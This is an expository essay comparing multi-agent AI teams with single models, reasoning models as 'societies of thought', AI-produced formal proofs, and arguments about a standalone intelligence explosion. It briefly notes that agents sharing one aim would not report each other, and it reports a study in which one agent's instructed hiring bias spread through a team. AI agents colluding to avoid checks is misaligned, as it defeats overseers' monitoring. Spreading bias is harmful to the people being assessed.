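There is less agreement about equal turn-taking and social sensitivity. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* describes an experiment in which scores on the eyes test predicted collective intelligence equally well in groups that met in person and groups that only typed to each other, which suggests that the test measures something broader than reading faces. In *The Insensitive Ruins It All*, the score of the least sensitive member mattered, not the average. But in *High-performing teams*, neither turn-taking,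 sensitivity nor the share of women had a significant link with a group's results, and conscientious members were a better sign of a good group. Sharing the talking equally may be sensible for other reasons, but it isn't a well-established way to make a group more intelligent.

A group also has to recognise a good answer when one of its members has it. Meslec and colleagues gave some groups a story about ants that follow their most successful forager, and let them work out their own rule from it. These groups came closest to their best member but were still 3.7 points behind, compared with 7.8 for groups told to agree on every item. There were only about a dozen groups of each kind, and the difference between following the best member and collaborating was not statistically significant in this experiment. Bees use a more elaborate method to choose a new nest site. Marshall describes a theory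 that, for the colony to balance speed and accuracy well, bees that support one site would need a way to inhibit those that support another. Biologists have since found such a "stop signal".

A group that only recognises the best answer can do no better than its best member. To do better, it has to correct that answer or combine knowledge that no single member has in full, as the firm did to get from the footbridge complaint to the repair. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Abdullah Almaatouq, Duncan Watts and colleagues varied how many parts a task had and how much those parts depended on each other. Teams were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex tasks, but not on simple ones. Efficiency depends on time as well as quality, so the best individual might have found an equally good solution by working longer.

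## Whether one AI system can do what many do together

A team of people is hard to compare fairly with one person, because nobody can copy the best member or give one person the working hours of ten. Both are easy with AI models. Many teams of AI agents consist of copies of one model, and researchers can count how much text each copy reads and writes. If one copy does as well as the team while processing the same total amount of text, the team has no abilities that the model lacks, although it may work faster. In either case, the model itself is made of many parts, since it is a network of artificial neurons.

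### One model playing every part

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose an engineering firm uses three AI agents to handle complaints about footbridges. The first sorts each complaint, the second suggests a cause, and the third checks the suggestion and returns it if something is wrong. If all three run on the same model, they differ only in their instructions, their tools and the text they have read.

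*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) includes a proof that a single copy of the model can reproduce any workflow of this kind. At each step, the workflow selects an agent, and the model chooses its next message m with probability

b(m | pᵢ, h)

Here b is the model, pᵢ is agent i's instructions, and h is the history of everything written so far. A single copy of the model, given the same instructions and history, assigns the same probability to each possible next message as agent i does. Each first message is therefore as likely from the single copy as from the group. The possible histories at the second step then have the same probabilities in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

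The proof assumes that a tool always returns the same result for the same input, and that the choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history and the tools' results. It also assumes that the model either makes fixed choices or uses the same random numbers in both versions. This last condition is stricter than necessary, because the two versions could give each result with the same probability without matching on every run. The proof excludes teams that mix different models, because a single model can't be expected to give another model's answers.

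The proof also assumes that every agent reads the whole history. If the firm wants its third agent to judge a suggestion without seeing the reasoning behind it, the single copy must not see that reasoning either. A program can arrange this by clearing the copy's text between steps, but the result is then the same workflow with the agents taking turns. The proposition is somewhat obvious, but it has a useful consequence. The number of copies makes no difference by itself, so if a team of copies outperforms one copy, the reason must be speed or the way its programmers divided up the text and instructions.

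The same paper's experiments used GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). A single copy of the model played every role in one long conversation, with each new role's instructions added at the end. Every role could therefore read everything, while agents in the original workflows generally couldn't, so the experiments don't follow the proof exactly. With workflows designed by a program called AFlow, the single copy scored within about one percentage point of the team on three benchmarks and fell behind on the other three. The largest gap was 3.7 points, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. With workflows from the paper's own program, the single copy did as well as the team or slightly better on all six. The paper estimates that it was also usually cheaper, because a model can reuse its processing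 of text it has already read.

Mixing models helped little. Teams that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku beat the best team of copies of a single model by half a point at most, and on one set of programming questions they scored more than four points lower. A program designed these mixed teams, so better ones may be possible.

### What a message can add

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that dividing a problem among agents can only lose information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent would have in front of it, and M the messages that the agents of a team pass on. The agents write M on the basis of C, so M can't contain any information about Y that C lacks:

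I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, a message based only on a set of notes can't carry more information about a question than the notes do. Suppose one of a footbridge's eight joints is loose, each is equally likely to be the loose one, and the inspection notes identify it. The notes then remove 3 bits of uncertainty. If one agent reads them and reports only that the loose joint is among the four on the north side, the message carries 1 bit. A second agent who reads only the message still has 2 bits of uncertainty and a one in four chance of picking the right joint. A fuller message could carry up to all 3 bits.

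The best possible use of C is also at least as accurate as the best possible use of M, because anyone who has C could write M themselves and use only that.

The argument requires a single agent that can use everything in C, as Tran and Kiela point out. Language models often miss details in long texts. If the notes run to 2,000 pages and one agent overlooks most of them, ten agents that each read 200 pages may together report more. The inequality compares the messages with the full notes, not with the part that a single agent manages to use.

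It also requires that one agent could have had all the information. On the *Palau*, neither sailor at the sights can see the landmarks on the other side of the ship, so each one's bearings give everyone else new information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that messages can add information only if the agents hold relevant evidence beyond what they all share. This evidence may be useless until someone combines it. If three agents each see one coin and the question is whether the number of heads is odd, seeing any two coins leaves the answer completely uncertain, but seeing all three settles it. Bar-Yam's three switches have the same structure.

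Even when both requirements hold, the inequality covers only information, not the work of using it. Anyone who knows the rules of multiplication has all the information needed to calculate 4,817 × 3,962. Most people still need to write down intermediate results, and a helper who worked some of them out would save them effort without adding any information. Many problems are hard for AI systems because of the work they require, even when no information is missing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore leaves it to experiments to determine whether discussion is a better use of computing time than more work by one agent.

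### Equal budgets

Five agents who discuss a question for two rounds make about ten calls to a model, so it isn't surprising if they do better than a single call. A fairer comparison is to have one model answer five times, without discussion, and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses results by Choi and colleagues to show that whether debate appears to help depends on the comparison. Across 14 combinations of models and benchmarks, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over five answers 74.7%.

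Tran and Kiela gave a single agent or a team of agents the same total number of thinking tokens, which make up the text a model writes for itself before it answers. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require a chain of facts, such as finding the birthplace of the director of a film based on a certain novel. In one kind of team, agents solved successive steps of the question and passed on their results. In another, two agents answered the question and criticised each other's answers. In a third, each agent had a different role, such as collecting facts or looking for pitfalls.

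| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Successive steps | Debate | Different roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

These are averages over all models and questions. With 100 tokens, none of the systems could do much useful reasoning. With 1,000, the single agent led clearly, but by 10,000 it was level with debate and with the team of agents in different roles. It also used far fewer tokens than the limit allowed, so it reached the same accuracy with less computation. But with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the standard single agent on the harder question set by 3 to 5 points at every limit from 500 tokens up, although Tran and Kiela consider most such differences too small to be reliable.

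The agents also failed on different questions. Of 1,175 questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent answered 389 correctly and the team that worked in steps answered 337, including 72 that the single agent got wrong. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had one would have given a score of 461. Part of the difficulty is therefore recognising a good answer, as it is in human groups.

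Tran and Kiela tested their point about context by corrupting the text. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better, but at 70% the team that worked in steps was clearly better. But adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics didn't put the team ahead, and that kind of distraction is probably closer to what happens when an agent reads a long document.

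All these questions involve only text. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared agents that had to use tools over many steps. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of steps in total. Their results on four of the six benchmarks show how much the task matters:

| Task | One agent | Best team | How the best team worked |
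|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing companies' finances | 34.9% | 63.1% | a coordinator directs the others |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | agents discuss as equals |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | agents discuss as equals |
| Planning how to make objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | a coordinator, with some direct discussion |

In the finance task, a single agent searched one source after another and covered too few, while a coordinator could send several agents to different sources at once. Making a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, requires looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check materials that all the agents could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The first two agents' work contributed nothing.

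Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to make results worse once one agent can solve about 45% of the tasks alone. On the office work, though, a single agent already solved 63% and the best team still did slightly better. The threshold may also partly reflect the kind of task, because teams helped most on the finance benchmark, where the work is easy to split up. The paper also estimates that agents working without any checks multiply errors 17-fold, but this refers to wasted work in the agents' records. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

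Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result for teams in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, which tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time, and a vote over ten answers was right 68.7%. With comparable computing time, debate reached 70.0%, and a "mixture of agents", in which several copies answer and later copies combine their answers, reached 71.4%. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on each percentage is almost 3 points. Comparing methods on the same questions is more precise, but advantages of 1.3 and 2.7 points over voting are still small.

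Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined nine studies, including all three of these. In 474 comparisons with repeated answers or matched budgets, the teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better in 74% of cases. Of the 123 teams that beat a single answer, 53 did not beat repeated answers. But six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, and the synthesis includes only 18 comparisons from Kim, Gu and colleagues, none of them from the finance task. The synthesis is good evidence that teams of copies often owe their advantage to extra computing, and weaker evidence about tasks that agents can divide among themselves.

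A test in the same paper shows how badly a team can handle information that really is divided. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose between four candidates. All five saw the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further facts, which favoured the right one. A single copy that saw all ten facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. After a discussion that used 30 times as many tokens, the five copies chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. They did slightly better, at 24.8%, when they received messages about unrelated problems. In only 6% of cases did every copy mention all the facts that it alone had been given.

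### Lost votes and shared mistakes

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) offers a theory of when a team of agents should outperform a single agent on the same budget. In this theory, the outcome depends on how much an agent improves with more time, how much of a message gets through, and how often agents make the same mistakes.

In the group of three from Condorcet's theorem, each member is right 60% of the time and the majority is right about 65% of the time. If one agent with three times as long to think would do better than that, it is better to use one agent. If whoever counts the votes misreads one vote in ten, the majority is right only 62% of the time. If they misread two in ten, it is right 59% of the time, which is less than the 60% each member achieves alone.

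In a large team, the result of one vote may be an input to the next, so these losses can accumulate. Liu and colleagues prove that such a hierarchy has a sharp threshold. Above it, a weak tendency towards the right answer grows from layer to layer, and below it the tendency fades until the result is no better than a coin toss. For votes of three with independent errors, the limit is one misread vote in six. Shared errors lower this limit.

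Liu and colleagues also show why a team would need layers. If an agent could read any number of messages, it would be best for one agent to read them all, by the same inequality that Tran and Kiela use. Layers are useful only because each agent can read a limited number of messages, which is similar to how Bar-Yam explains layers of managers. Liu and colleagues tested their predictions in simulations that share the theory's assumptions, so the theory has so far been better at explaining the experiments above than at predicting new ones.

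Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and discussion can make this worse. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues studied teams of agents that wrote code, assessed job applicants and reviewed scientific papers. The agents' scores moved closer together from round to round and became harder to change. In the hiring test, the researchers told one agent to favour stereotypical candidates. Its bias spread to the others and remained after the researchers removed that agent. Running the team again with different random choices didn't solve the problem, and neither did mixing models from different companies, which often missed the same things.

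### A society of thought

Reasoning models write a long text before they answer, and it can read like a conversation. While working on a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 objected to its own earlier step with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, think such models reason well because they simulate a group whose members question and correct each other.

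They collected answers to 8,262 problems from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and compared them with answers from similar models that had no training in reasoning. They used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to identify four kinds of conversational behaviour in each text: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives and attempts to reconcile them. After allowing for differences in length, DeepSeek-R1's texts were 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of perspective. These behaviours were more common on harder problems.

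Kim, Lai and colleagues tested whether conversation improves reasoning by changing a model's internal activity. The model was much smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and had been trained on its output. They used a method that breaks the activity down into 32,768 "features", each of which responds to something different in the text. One responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and is active mostly in conversations. The researchers had the model play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 problems from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

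This is good evidence that the feature affects performance, but it is less clear that conversation does. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind. Strengthening the "Oh!" feature also made the model check its results more often, which is particularly useful in Countdown, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. From a statistical analysis, Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that such strategies account for only about a fifth of the gain. They call the rest a direct effect, which could include anything else the feature changes.

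In a further experiment, a small model learned Countdown by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour leads to rewards. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on correct answers and the rest on the format. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58% in 250 steps. Questions and conflicts between perspectives also became more common, although nothing rewarded them directly. By step 120, the model's text contained two distinguishable voices that referred to themselves as "we".

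The researchers also trained models on worked solutions before the reinforcement learning began. Some models saw solutions written as dialogue, and others saw the same problems solved by one voice. After 40 steps, the models trained on dialogue were right 38% of the time and the others 28%. With a different small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. Dialogue therefore seems to help small models learn this kind of task, although a version of the first model without this preparation eventually caught up.

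None of this establishes that there is more than one reasoner. An AI judge estimated the number of voices in each text, and Kim, Lai and colleagues checked the judge against transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. The judge estimated the number of speakers well, and assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show whether the judge would find several voices when one person argues with herself on paper. The footbridge engineer might write in her notebook, "It can't be the joint, they replaced it in May," and below that, "Unless they reused the old bolts." A judge could reasonably find two perspectives there, though one engineer wrote both lines.

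The researchers also looked at the model's internal activity. Strengthening the "Oh!" feature activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. But the same might happen in a model writing a novel with many characters, which a single author can write.

A processor, as defined at the beginning, has its own state, which changes with what it takes in. The whole network produces each word of a reasoning text after reading the earlier words of every voice, so the voices have no separate states and none can have information that another lacks. Each voice also uses the entire model, whereas the members of Minsky's society are much simpler than the mind they form.

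The same doubt applies to some teams of AI agents. By the simulation proposition, three copies that share a complete transcript produce the same texts, with the same probabilities, as one copy that writes all three parts, so the transcript can't show which produced it. Using separate agents affects the result when they have read different things, for example when one has searched a company's accounts and another the news. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to choose between a simulated group and a single mind that simulates one.

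### Fermat's Last Theorem

Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude translated a proof of the theorem into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), this took 11 days and produced 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents did the work, all running the same internal model.

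The agents worked through Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University helped build. Their research group, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. People or agents can work on different parts of the tree at the same time, and the platform tracks which theorems depend on which. According to Anthropic, each statement also had a description in ordinary language, so that agents could search for earlier results and reuse them.

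The tree is a collective mental map in Heylighen's sense, and the agents coordinate through it by stigmergy, because any free agent can see which theorems still lack a proof and work on one.

This kind of mathematics also avoids most of the problems that make other teams of copies disappointing. An agent that wants to use a theorem needs only its statement, which may be a few lines long, and can ignore the hundreds of lines that prove it. Lean checks the proof, so a mistake in one branch can't pass unnoticed into another, even if all the agents are prone to the same mistake. An outside check like this is one of the conditions under which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expects communication to be worthwhile. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof contains no unproved placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

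The division of the problem came partly from people. The plan closely followed Wiles's argument, and Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies the source as a 1995 exposition. This blog post is by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a separate effort to translate a more modern proof. The agents had a known route, but they had to fill in an enormous amount of detail that human readers take for granted. Martin describes a later run in which 1,000 agents, using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, again produced a formal proof, this time with general tools and a shared database. This suggests that the specialised platform was not essential, but both runs needed some shared record of what the agents had already proved.

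Neither run included a comparison with a single copy on the same budget. The simulation proposition implies that one copy could in principle have done the same work by taking each agent's turn in order, since all the agents in a run used the same model. In the first run, dozens of agents produced about six billion tokens in 11 days. At 100 tokens a second, one copy would have needed almost two years. It couldn't have kept all that text in context, so it would have had to start each new theorem from the shared record and whatever else the corresponding agent had read. A reader could not tell from the finished proof whether one copy or dozens of agents had produced it.

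## Arguments that a standalone intelligence is impossible or incoherent

Finding out whether one AI or several did a piece of work takes evidence about the particular system. Some writers think the answer is the same for every system, because a standalone intelligence could never exist or the idea makes no sense. They base their arguments on what minds are made of, what minds need from their surroundings, and how a machine compares with the network around it.

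### Having parts

The simplest argument concerns what minds consist of:

1. Every known intelligence consists of interacting processors.
2. Nothing that consists of interacting processors is a single thing.
3. Therefore no known intelligence is a single thing.

The first premise has a lot of support, from brains and ant colonies to language models. But it covers only known intelligences, so the conclusion does too.

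An undivided intelligence is at least conceivable. An agent in the Legg-Hutter sense could be a table with one row for each possible history, listing the action to take. The rows don't interact, and looking one up is hardly a division of labour. After 20 yes-or-no observations, the table needs about a million rows. After 300, it needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build such a table for a long task, and one could object that whoever filled it in did the thinking.

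*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes AIXI, an ideal agent that would get the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. AIXI's mathematical definition specifies what it does in every situation but not what it is made of. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and any machine that approximates it will have parts. The first premise may therefore hold for everything anyone could build, but that doesn't make the idea of an undivided intelligence incoherent.

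The main problem is the second premise. If having parts ruled out being one thing, there would be no single cells, bridges or people. There would also be no single networks, yet Heylighen treats the Global Brain as one superhuman intelligence with billions of members. Anyone who uses this premise against a standalone machine must also reject the idea of a collective mind.

Someone could weaken the premise to the claim that nothing is single if its parts are themselves intelligent. This is more plausible, but it no longer covers most known intelligences, since neurons are not intelligent in the ordinary sense. Evans and colleagues would count the debate among voices in reasoning models, which they call a "society of thought", as a case of intelligent parts, but one model can write all the voices.

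It may also not matter much whether we count a system as one agent or many. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a hundred agents have the same practical consequences as a single agency if, from the outside, they pursue goals in the same coherent way. The count matters more to someone who wants one agent to check another, because agents that share one aim won't report each other.

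### Heylighen's reply to Chalmers

The best-known exchange on this question began with the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), which starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Chalmers divides this "intelligence explosion" into three steps: AI at the human level, AI above it, and AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, assuming that no catastrophe, shortage of resources or decision to stop prevents them.

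The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the article. Heylighen (2012), in *A brain in a vat cannot break out*, rejects the idea of such an explosion inside a closed machine. His case amounts to this:

1. Intelligence depends on a rich and constant exchange with the outside world through senses and actions.
2. A standalone AI would be sealed off from the world, like a brain that someone keeps alive in a vat.
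3. Without outside input, a system's attempts to improve itself level off.
4. Therefore superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technologies.

The first premise comes from embodied cognition, the view that thinking grows out of having and using a body. The AI researcher Francois Chollet made a similar argument in 2017, citing children who grew up in the wild without human company and could no longer learn language when they returned. Yudkowsky replies that this is to be expected of an evolved brain, because nearly all children grow up around other people and so evolution did not select for brains that could manage without them. The cases are evidence about how human minds develop, and other kinds of intelligence may not need the same conditions.

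The premise also has two possible meanings: that an intelligence depends on its surroundings, or that it includes them. The first could be true without the second, just as a plant depends on sunlight but doesn't include the sun.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet contains an example that makes the difference clear, although he uses it for another purpose. A program has to predict a coin that may be biased. It follows Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of heads after M heads and N tails is

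(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before the first toss, the program gives heads a probability of 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 67%. The program depends on the coin, because without any tosses it would stay at 1/2 forever. But the coin isn't part of the program, which keeps its ability to learn when someone moves it to another coin.

Yudkowsky uses the rule to answer Chollet's argument that general intelligence does not exist because no method can beat chance across all conceivable problems. Most conceivable sequences of tosses have no pattern, and no method can predict those. In a world that does have patterns, a method that can learn many of them is more general than one that always predicts 73%. Yudkowsky adds that people can work on the Moon, where no human ancestor ever lived, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth.

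Heylighen's conclusion needs the stronger meaning. An intelligence that only depends on its surroundings is open, but it can still have a boundary and abilities of its own. Chalmers isn't opposed to the stronger meaning in principle. In 1998 he and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. But even if the engineer's notes are part of her mind, the boundary only moves from her skin to her notebook. Heylighen would need a reason why it must always extend to include other people.

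The second premise describes hardly anyone's idea of advanced AI. Chalmers (2012) says in *The singularity*, a reply to the commentaries, that if a body and a culture are crucial to intelligence, engineers can build them in. They could give the AI a robotic body and put it among other intelligent systems, or they could simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain, which would take more computing power. Yudkowsky knows of no major writer on the subject who thinks problem solving is possible without an environment.

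The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, another of the commentators, came closest to proposing a sealed AI, because he wanted to confine advanced AI permanently for safety. Even so, somebody would have to give the system questions and read its answers, or there would be no point in building it.

Simulated surroundings have a weakness that Chalmers doesn't discuss. A simulated footbridge sways according to its programmers' equations, so if a bolt on the real bridge has rusted without their knowledge, an AI that studies only the simulation won't find out. A simulation can provide the kind of exchange that a mind may need to develop, but it can't replace observation of the real world.

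### When self-improvement levels off

Heylighen's third premise bears most directly on an intelligence explosion. Chalmers complains that Heylighen is sceptical without really engaging with the steps of the argument. This is a little unfair, because levelling off would block the third step.

One of Heylighen's arguments is that a system without values cannot judge which changes are improvements, so its progress would slow and converge. Chalmers calls the point intriguing. He replies that the only reason Heylighen gives for an AI lacking values is that values need a rich environment, so the worry doesn't apply to an AI in such an environment.

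Intelligence can also level off for a purely numerical reason, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott raised in the same set of commentaries. If the first generation of machines gains 10 points of intelligence and each later generation gains half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never reaches 20. Chalmers answers that his definition excludes such a series, because each step must be at least some fixed size. But a definition can't ensure that the next step is possible. Chalmers accepts that much depends on his proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. He has no conclusive argument for it, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it.

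Whether a system levels off without outside input depends on the subject. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, whereas the earlier AlphaGo had started from a large collection of human games. After three days, AlphaGo Zero was far better than any human. Go allows this because its rules determine everything that can happen on the board, so a computer can produce as much experience as it needs. But the rules of physics don't determine whether someone tightened the footbridge's bolts last May. A sealed system could become very good at working out what follows from the information it has, but it couldn't learn facts that this information leaves open.

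Heylighen's argument also depends on what "outside" means. Yudkowsky points out that human civilisation taught itself, in a sense, since nobody learned from aliens. Humanity did receive input from nature, however. If Heylighen's premise means that a mind needs observations, it is reasonable, and a single machine with cameras and instruments can make them. If it means that a mind needs other minds outside it, the Global Brain would level off too, because it would already include everyone.

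Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether self-improvement will speed up or fizzle out. They distinguish three ways it could happen. AI systems could write better code and design better chips for their successors. They could produce tools, proofs and data that later systems reuse. They could also divide work among themselves and use the time saved to specialise further. In the last case, a machine that improved itself would become a network of AI systems with no people in it.

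Their reasons for expecting a slowdown mostly concern feedback. Even very fast digital researchers have to wait for experiments, and nobody knows how to judge general intelligence reliably once it is well above the human level. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. But developers can have a model work longer on each answer, keep the best answers and train the next model on those, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games. Heylighen is right that feedback is important, but it can come from simulators, laboratories and proof-checking programs as well as from people.

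### An algorithm for 3-SAT

Heylighen's conclusion can also be read as a prediction that no machine will do superhuman intellectual work without people as part of the system. A result from October 2026 is an unusually direct test of that prediction.

许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, an article in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, uses switches to explain a problem called 3-SAT. Each rule in a list specifies a position for each of three switches, and the rule holds if at least one of them is in its specified position. For example, the rule "A on, B off or C on" fails only when A is off, B is on and C is off, one of the eight possible settings of the three switches. The problem is to find out whether any setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. Engineers can translate some problems in chip design, scheduling and cryptography into this form.

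Each additional switch doubles the number of settings, so ten switches have 1,024 settings and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programmers knew many shortcuts, but even these took exponential time in the worst case. In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this would always be so, a conjecture that became known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

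Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves the hypothesis. The number of steps its algorithm takes is 2 to the power of something that grows more slowly than n, the number of switches. If that exponent were, purely for illustration, the square root of n, 100 switches would take about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. The result concerns very large problems, so it doesn't by itself make everyday ones quicker to solve. The algorithm also counts how many settings satisfy all the rules, which is a harder problem than finding out whether one exists.

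According to Anthropic, an internal research version of Claude found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens, which would take one copy about 39 hours at 100 tokens a second. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the proof passed Lean's checks. OpenAI's model independently disproved the hypothesis at about the same time.

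In another example, a person played a slightly larger role. Anthropic describes in a separate account how an unreleased version of Claude improved a bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. After its first 650 ideas failed, Sumner asked it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Sumner contributed the problem and some encouragement, but no mathematics.

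These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that superhuman intelligence needs people as working members. They also count against the importance of a body, since language models learn mostly from text. But the models did interact with an environment. The copies that worked on the zeta function tested their ideas on a computer, which provides most of the environment needed for mathematics.

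People still contributed by writing the enormous amount of text that a language model learns from, and those people have bodies and talk to each other. Evans and colleagues describe each of a model's parameters, the numbers that its training adjusts, as "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". They conclude that the machine takes in social intelligence in written form. This is the strongest surviving part of Heylighen's case.

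If the coin program's programmers start it off as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, its first prediction for heads is 73/100, or 73%. If someone else really did get those results from 98 tosses, the program may be nearly right about a coin it has never observed. It can also still learn. After 1,000 tosses of a different coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its prediction is about 143/1,100, or 13%. Training on human text gives a model a far richer set of other people's observations. Somebody had to make those observations, but the model doesn't need those people afterwards.

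The same is true of human beings. A mathematician who learned to speak and count from other people could move to a cabin with a few books and prove a theorem there, and the theorem would still be her own work. If learning from others ruled out being a separate intelligence, no person would be one.

Dependence on text matters more where the text is out of date or was never written. Mathematics is an especially favourable subject because its facts don't change and a program can check a proof. The results are therefore weaker evidence about problems like a swaying bridge, where someone may have to inspect the bolts.

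Genewein and colleagues also describe a possible "abstraction barrier", in which a system that learns mainly from human concepts can't form new ones from raw data, as scientists have sometimes done. The 3-SAT result doesn't settle whether this barrier exists. Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works, including several on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system discovered in the nineteenth century, so the algorithm may combine existing ideas in a new way. Much of human mathematics does the same. The citations also don't show which works the model used, since researchers helped prepare the paper.

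People also helped make the discovery useful. According to 许, Impagliazzo called the first version of OpenAI's proof completely unreadable. A group including him, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT wrote a clearer version before OpenAI published the result. Other mathematicians needed this network of people to understand the proof, though finding the proof didn't require it.

### The network's lead

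A defender of the Global Brain could accept that machines may work alone and still deny that one could ever get ahead:

1. Whatever improves a standalone machine also improves the network, because people can use the machine.
2. The network also has abilities that the machine lacks.
3. Therefore the network is always more intelligent than the machine.
4. Therefore there will never be a standalone superintelligence.

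The first premise depends on people having access to the machine. In both of Anthropic's examples, the model was internal or unreleased, so most of the network couldn't use it. Even with access, a group may ignore the best answer or fail to recognise it, as the students ranking survival items did. Someone could make the premise true by definition, by counting the machine as part of the network and assuming that the network always uses the machine's answer when it is better, but the premise would then no longer be a claim about actual networks.

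The second premise may be true today but matter less every year. Suppose a machine solves 700 of 1,000 problems, and people solve 100 of the rest. If a later machine solves 990, and people can solve only two of the remaining ten, the network of people and machine still beats the machine alone, but its lead has fallen from 100 problems to two. Similarly, for some years a strong chess player with a computer could beat the computer alone, but chess programs are now so good that a human partner adds little.

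Genewein and colleagues consider a definition based on this idea, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. Researchers could use this definition to test the claim that the gap never closes. Genewein and colleagues prefer another definition because this one sets a very high bar and could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete. Somebody would still have to use the system for purposes that people care about.

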